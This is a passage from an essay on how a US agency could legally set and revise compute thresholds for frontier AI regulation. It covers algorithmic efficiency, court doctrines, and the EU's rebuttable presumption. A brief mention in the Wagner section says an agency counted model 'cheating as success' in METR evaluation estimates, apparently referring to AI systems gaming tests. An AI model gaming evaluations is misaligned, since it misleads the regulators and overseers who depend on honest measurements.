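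A numerical threshold also leaves open which computation the agency should count. The EU includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Many published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A developer close to the threshold would argue for the narrower count, and a court might have to decide.

A dispute over electric motors illustrates this risk for agencies. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because the court applied *Chevron*. According to *Legal Considerations*, the department would have a harder time today. The horsepower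 limits were clear, but that would not have given the department the authority to set them.

### A threshold that Congress writes

If Congress sets the compute threshold in the statute, a developer can't challenge it as arbitrary and capricious. The developer could still dispute whether its model crossed the threshold, which is mostly a question of fact, or argue that the law is unconstitutional. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), ordinary economic legislation survives a claim of unequal treatment if anyone can conceive of a rational basis for it, and Congress need not produce any evidence. A licence requirement that counted as a prior restraint on speech would face a stricter test.

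This protection makes the number harder to correct. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new law could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Computing power gets cheaper, so the cost threshold would eventually have excluded models that used more than 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million to train.

Even an agency with the power to revise a compute threshold may find it legally safer to keep it than to add a capability test. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical federal law that requires licences for frontier models and tells the Commerce Department to define them. The department starts with a compute threshold, then adds a capability test ten years later to cover a new kind of AI that needs little training compute. A sceptical court might hold, under the major-questions doctrine, that Congress had not clearly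 authorised a new and wider licensing scheme based on less objective criteria. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the law that the agency may use capability tests.

### How quickly the number goes wrong

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start will need 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years.

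| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

In every row, a developer could match the original model after a year without coming near a 10^26 threshold. At a sixfold rate, it could match the model while staying below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

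The real rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, which gives the first row of the table. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated a doubling every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. At those rates, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold each year. Erben and colleagues warn that such rates are hard to check for the largest models, because the experiments would cost too much, and that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. An agency that wrote one rate into a rule would be relying on another measurement that nobody has validated at that scale.

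These rates also leave out some improvements that developers make after the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that methods such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve capability as much as increasing training compute 5- to 30-fold. Even at the low end of that range, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might match one trained with 10^26. Specialised models can stay far below any practical threshold. Biden's order set a separate limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because they can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

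A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Developers have generally used efficiency gains to train bigger models, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so models above 10^25 soon become ordinary. Erben and colleagues projected how many would have passed that threshold by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to about 2,000. A Commission spokesman described both problems to Out-Law, saying that large numbers of models had probably exceeded the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

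The right correction depends on what the threshold is for. If the agency wants to examine only the largest models, it should raise the threshold about as fast as training runs grow, from 10^26 to at least 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. If it wants to cover every model with a given capability, and efficiency improves threefold a year, it should lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same two years, less than 1/140 of the other figure. Erben and colleagues favour identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. An American agency would have to state its purpose, because a court could not otherwise judge whether the threshold was reasonable.

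### Wagner's "science charade"

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), law professor Wendy Wagner argued that legal risk can also lead agencies to present policy choices as if science had settled them. For example, scientists can test a chemical on rats at high doses, but they often can't determine how many people it will harm at low doses. Officials have to fill the gap with an assumption about how cautious to be, then describe the resulting limit as a scientific finding.

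Wagner partly blamed the courts. Judges expect evidence for a standard and defer most readily on technical questions, so an official who admits to making a value judgment gives challengers something to attack. She thought that disguising value judgments as technical ones caused delay, because agencies keep looking for research to settle questions that research can't answer. It also prevents the public from debating the choice the agency actually made.

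The example denial fits her description. The agency made a policy choice when it counted cheating as success, but in its letter it presented 270 hours as a measurement.

But courts do not always reward this kind of pretence. EPA won the leaded gasoline case after admitting what it did not know, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission lost the foam case after claiming too much precision. An agency's lawyers might still advise it to play down its value judgments, because they can't predict which judges will hear the case.

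Emily Hammond Meazell, another administrative law scholar, drew a different lesson in a 2011 article on "super deference", the very generous review that courts associate with *Baltimore Gas*. She argued that if judges stop asking questions once an agency invokes science, the agency has a reason to describe its decisions as scientific, and that closer review could discourage this charade. Judge Leventhal's opinion in the gasoline case is broadly consistent with her view.

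Wagner later found that agencies can do better even when they expect to be sued. In a 2013 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, she praised EPA's reviews of its air-quality standards, in which staff first assess the research and then set out the policy options in a separate document. An AI agency could do the same by publishing all three of METR's estimates in one document and explaining in another why it counts cheating as success.

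Her account of the charade and the history of the car-safety agency's turn to recalls both rest on case studies, which can't show how often fear of judges caused the behaviour. Agencies may also invoke science to avoid blame from politicians or because a statute forbids them to consider costs.

Compute thresholds are a poor example of the charade, because officials have been open about their weakness. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". After public consultation, the Commission also raised its proposed figure for general-purpose models tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23, which suggests it did not regard the figure as a scientific constant. The greater danger is that people start to treat the number as the goal. Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in lighter rules, warns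 in *The Limits of Thresholds* that companies may game the threshold instead of reducing risk.

### Combining a number with judgment

The EU treats its threshold as a rebuttable presumption. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute can argue that the model's capabilities do not make it a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials can therefore rely on the threshold in easy cases and correct it in either direction when it misclassifies a model.

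American courts would probably accept a similar presumption. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Transportation* (1997), the D.C. Circuit required a sound and rational connection between the fact an agency proves and the fact it presumes. Training compute has such a connection to general capability, but its connection to "unreasonable risk" is weaker. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court set aside a standard after the agency had presumed danger and left industry to disprove it. The statute should therefore create the presumption itself rather than leave it to the agency.

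The right to rebut a presumption is also of little use to a developer who has no accepted way to do so. The developer would have to offer the same unvalidated evaluations that the agency was trying to avoid. The agency could specify in advance what evidence would be enough, such as results from two independent laboratories showing that the model performs worse than models already on sale.

Another approach is to use the threshold only to trigger an individual review. *Certified Safe* does this, though Salvador lists among the scheme's five main challenges that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* also treats compute as a filter. A safe model wrongly caught by the threshold then faces some extra testing rather than the loss of its licence, and the agency needs to show only that large models deserve a closer look.

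The compute filter does not make the later decision easier to defend. Once a model is under review, the agency still has to decide whether it is too dangerous, and the developer can still challenge the time horizon and the 24-hour limit. The filter can also miss an efficient model, so the agency would need a power like the Commission's to call in models below the threshold.

Scheduled revisions keep a compute threshold up to date. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year, and the Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Center for Data Innovation points out that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. An American agency would struggle to revise its threshold twice a year because issuing a rule can take up to eight months.

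Congress could let the agency put a new threshold into effect immediately and take comments afterwards. Or the agency could go through notice and comment once to adopt a formula, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run, and then update the figure each year. Erben and colleagues argue that a formula would make it harder for developers to plan, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. The one-tenth formula would also keep raising the threshold as models grew, even if smaller models were becoming more dangerous.

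A deadline for each review would help too. In a survey for the Administrative Conference, agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. The agency would also have to follow its current threshold until it changed that threshold, as EPA learned with its safety margin of 1,000.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators rely less on numbers at first and instead impose broad duties, such as a duty to develop and deploy frontier AI safely, while closely watching how companies carry them out. It says regulators should write more specific rules as they learn which practices work. This approach suits a field without validated tests, because developers currently know more about their models than any regulator does. But Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on several assumptions, including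 that developers can cope with legal uncertainty and that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate.

A broad duty built on a word such as "reasonable" would probably survive *Loper Bright*, but individual decisions applying it would be harder to defend. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that two broadcasters had violated indecency rules, because they had not had fair notice that brief swearing or nudity could count as indecent. An AI agency that punished a developer for failing to be "safe" could lose for the same reason. It could reduce that risk by issuing warnings and publishing examples from its early inspections, and imposing penalties only once those examples had made the duty clear to developers.
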